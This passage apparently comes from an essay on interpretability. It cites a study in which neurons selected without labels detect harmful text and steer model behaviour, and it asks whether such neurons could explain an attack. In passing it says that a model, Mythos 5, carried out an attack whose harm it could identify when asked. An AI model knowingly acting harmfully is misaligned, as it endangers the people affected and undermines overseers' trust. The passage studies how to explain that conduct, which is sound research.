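For harm, there is some evidence of practical value. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) selected neurons in open models without labelled examples. The neurons generally detected harmful text better than keyword search, though usually less well than trained classifiers, and they steered behaviour about as well as trained methods. But Mythos 5 could already identify the harm in its attack when asked, so a neuron that detects harm would explain the attack only if researchers could trace how it affected, or failed to affect, what the model did next.
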